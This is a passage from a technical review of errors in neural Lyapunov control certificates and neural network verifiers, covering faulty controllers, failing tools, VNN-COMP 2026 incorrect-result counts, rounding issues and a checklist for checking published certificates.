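Li and colleagues tested the controllers that Wang and Fazlyab released with their continuous-time method. None of them produced the required control input at the target. The output was 0.3733 for the double integrator and −0.0633 for the Van der Pol oscillator, and both should have been zero.

The double integrator is a cart with dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u. At the origin, the controller outputs u = 0.3733, so a cart at rest on the target accelerates away from it. The origin is therefore not an equilibrium. No Lyapunov function V can prove convergence to it, because V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, so V must rise as the cart leaves.

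To see where the decrease condition fails, suppose that the controller near the target is u = 0.3733 − x₁ − 2x₂. Without the constant, V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂² would be a valid Lyapunov function. With it, the rate of change of V is

−x₁² − x₂² + 0.3733(x₁ + x₂).

This is positive inside a disc of diameter 0.53 whose edge passes through the origin. At (0.1, 0.1), for example, it is +0.055. The cart comes to rest at x₁ = 0.3733, where the controller's output is zero.

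A check can miss this error if the neighbourhood it excludes around the target is large enough, just as it can miss an unstable target. If the controller reacted ten times as strongly to position, the cart would stop only 0.037 from the target, inside an excluded neighbourhood of radius 0.1. With a radius of 10⁻⁶, like the one Yarbrough and colleagues use, a check that requires V to decrease would fail at the cart's resting point, because V doesn't change there.

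Li and colleagues conclude that the guarantee is vacuous. That is true of convergence to the target, though a proof that trajectories end up near it could still hold. Their own theorem also proves only this weaker property, and it doesn't require the target to be an equilibrium. They enforce that separately, through the formula for the controller:

u(x) = c · tanh(N(x) − N(x*) + arctanh(u*/c)).

Here N is the network, c is the input limit, x* is the target, and u* is the input needed at the target. At the target, the two network terms cancel, so the output is exactly u*. A local argument could therefore complete the convergence proof for these controllers, but not for controllers that push the state off the target.

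Li and colleagues found a related mistake in the code for neural Lyapunov control, the 2019 method of Chang, Roohi and Gao. Its path-tracking controller has no bias term, so it outputs zero at the target. This is correct for the inverted pendulum, but path tracking needs a non-zero steering input at the target. Someone had already reported the problem in the project's code repository, and the report was still open. Yang and colleagues link to reports of errors and reproducibility problems when the method is applied to systems with more than two states.

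These are the two continuous-time methods that Li and colleagues left out of their comparison. The errors also weaken Wang and Fazlyab's claim to have verified regions two to four times as large as those of other methods, since their controllers don't keep the target at rest. Yang and colleagues' path-tracking plot includes a region for the 2019 method. If that region came from the faulty code, it isn't a region of attraction for the target.

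### Tools that fail on particular inputs

RPM, the older region-listing program, goes wrong where many region boundaries meet, and it failed on both Lyapunov functions that Yarbrough and colleagues gave it. Their training method fixes the first-layer biases at zero, so all 24 first-layer planes in their Lyapunov function for the Lorenz system pass through the origin. In a typical three-input network, at most three boundary planes meet at any point.

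They don't trace the fault in RPM's code, but a simple network shows how such cases can cause errors. The function |x₁| = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) has two neurons that switch at the same boundary. A program that crosses the boundary by switching only one of them gets a combination that occurs on neither side. If it concludes that there is no region there, it misses half the plane, and a stability proof could overlook violations in that half. Hyperlyve switches all neurons that share a boundary together. Relucent, the other older program, also handled both Lyapunov functions, so its comparison with Hyperlyve is unaffected.

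Yarbrough and colleagues recorded the two-stage method's result on the two-link arm as an error, although two of its runs certified an infinitesimal region. Counting certificates alone would have given the method two successes. The narrowing band in its verifier could have produced such regions, because a run can succeed however thin the band becomes, but Yarbrough and colleagues don't say whether this happened.

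### Incorrect verdicts in VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP gives the broadest evidence on how often verifiers are wrong. Under its scoring, answering raises a tool's score on average only if the tool is right at least 94% of the time. The table gives the results Ladner and colleagues report for the 2026 main track. The other five tools had no incorrect results.

| Tool | Problems solved | Incorrect results | Incorrect share of answers |
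|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | 0.06% |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | 0.6% |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | 0.9% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |

These figures combine invalid counterexamples, which waste time but don't certify anything false, with false proofs, which are much worse for a stability certificate. Agate received no credit for any counterexample, which fits the late programming mistake that its developer reported. The developer has since fixed the mistake and extended the tests. For the other tools, the totals don't show how many of the errors were false proofs.

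False proofs are also harder to detect. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) states that when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. The same rule applied in 2026. A false proof therefore isn't penalised if no other tool finds a counterexample.

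A low error count under this rule is weak evidence that a tool is sound. SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs from samples and a local search, and its developer says that its "holds" verdicts are unsound. Yet it returned 204 correct "holds" verdicts and had only two incorrect results in total.

Two of the 2026 benchmarks address this problem, though neither involves a dynamical system. SAT ReLU encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks, half with a solution and half without, so the right answers are known. SoundnessBench includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard gradient searches struggle to find.

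### Rounding errors

Some disagreements between tools come from rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the input of a counterexample had to meet the conditions exactly. If the network's output missed them by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still received its points, but the organisers didn't use the result to penalise tools that had proved the property.

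That tolerance is large compared with the margins in stability proofs. In the earlier example dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x²/2, V decreases at a rate of less than 10⁻⁴ everywhere within 0.01 of the target, so a false counterexample there would fall within the tolerance.

A verifier's calculations also involve rounding. α,β-CROWN can use 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and the choice matters for a proof that extends to within 10⁻⁶ of the target. The two-link arm needs a torque of about 53 N·m to stay in place, and neighbouring 32-bit numbers of that size are 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ apart. If the net restoring torque grows by 10 N·m per radian, it is only 10⁻⁵ N·m at 10⁻⁶ radians from the target. That is less than three times the spacing, so rounding could easily change the torque's sign. With 64-bit numbers, the spacing is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is far smaller than the restoring torque.

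Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller, but a sound verifier also has to account for them. PyRAT's developers say it does. In 2025 they made this claim without restriction, and the tool ran on a machine without a graphics card. In 2026 they limited the claim to CPU calculations, but the tool ran on a machine with a graphics card, so the guarantee may not cover all of its 2026 results. The competition's organisers want tools to eventually output proofs of the properties they verify, which a separate program could check without relying on the verifier.

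### Checks on a published certificate

Readers who have the code and the trained networks can make most of these checks without repeating the full proof:

1. Evaluate the controller at the target and put the result into the equations of motion. Every rate of change should be zero, apart from rounding. The correct input may not be zero: each rotor of Li and colleagues' 3D quadrotor has to supply 1.19 N to hover.
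2. Draw random states from the stated domain and count how many the code actually checks. For DITL's aircraft, this would have given 53% instead of almost 100%.
3. Search for violations with more starting points and more steps than the authors used. One real violation refutes the certificate, but finding none proves nothing.
4. Find the volume of the certified region, the size of the excluded hole, and the proof that trajectories can't leave the region. A reported success rate doesn't reveal whether the region is too small to be useful.
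5. Note the exact version of the code. Two versions of DITL's code released within three weeks of each other gave different outcomes on the same aircraft.
6. Repeat the final proof with 64-bit numbers and, if possible, with a different type of verifier. Two tools that use the same bounding method may share a mistake.
7. Compare figures that appear in more than one table. Yarbrough and colleagues list 8,222 linear regions for a Lorenz Lyapunov function in one table and 10,868 in another, although both networks have two layers of 24 neurons. They may be separately trained networks, but the paper doesn't say. The same check reveals the certified areas that Li and colleagues appear to have copied into their table of training times.
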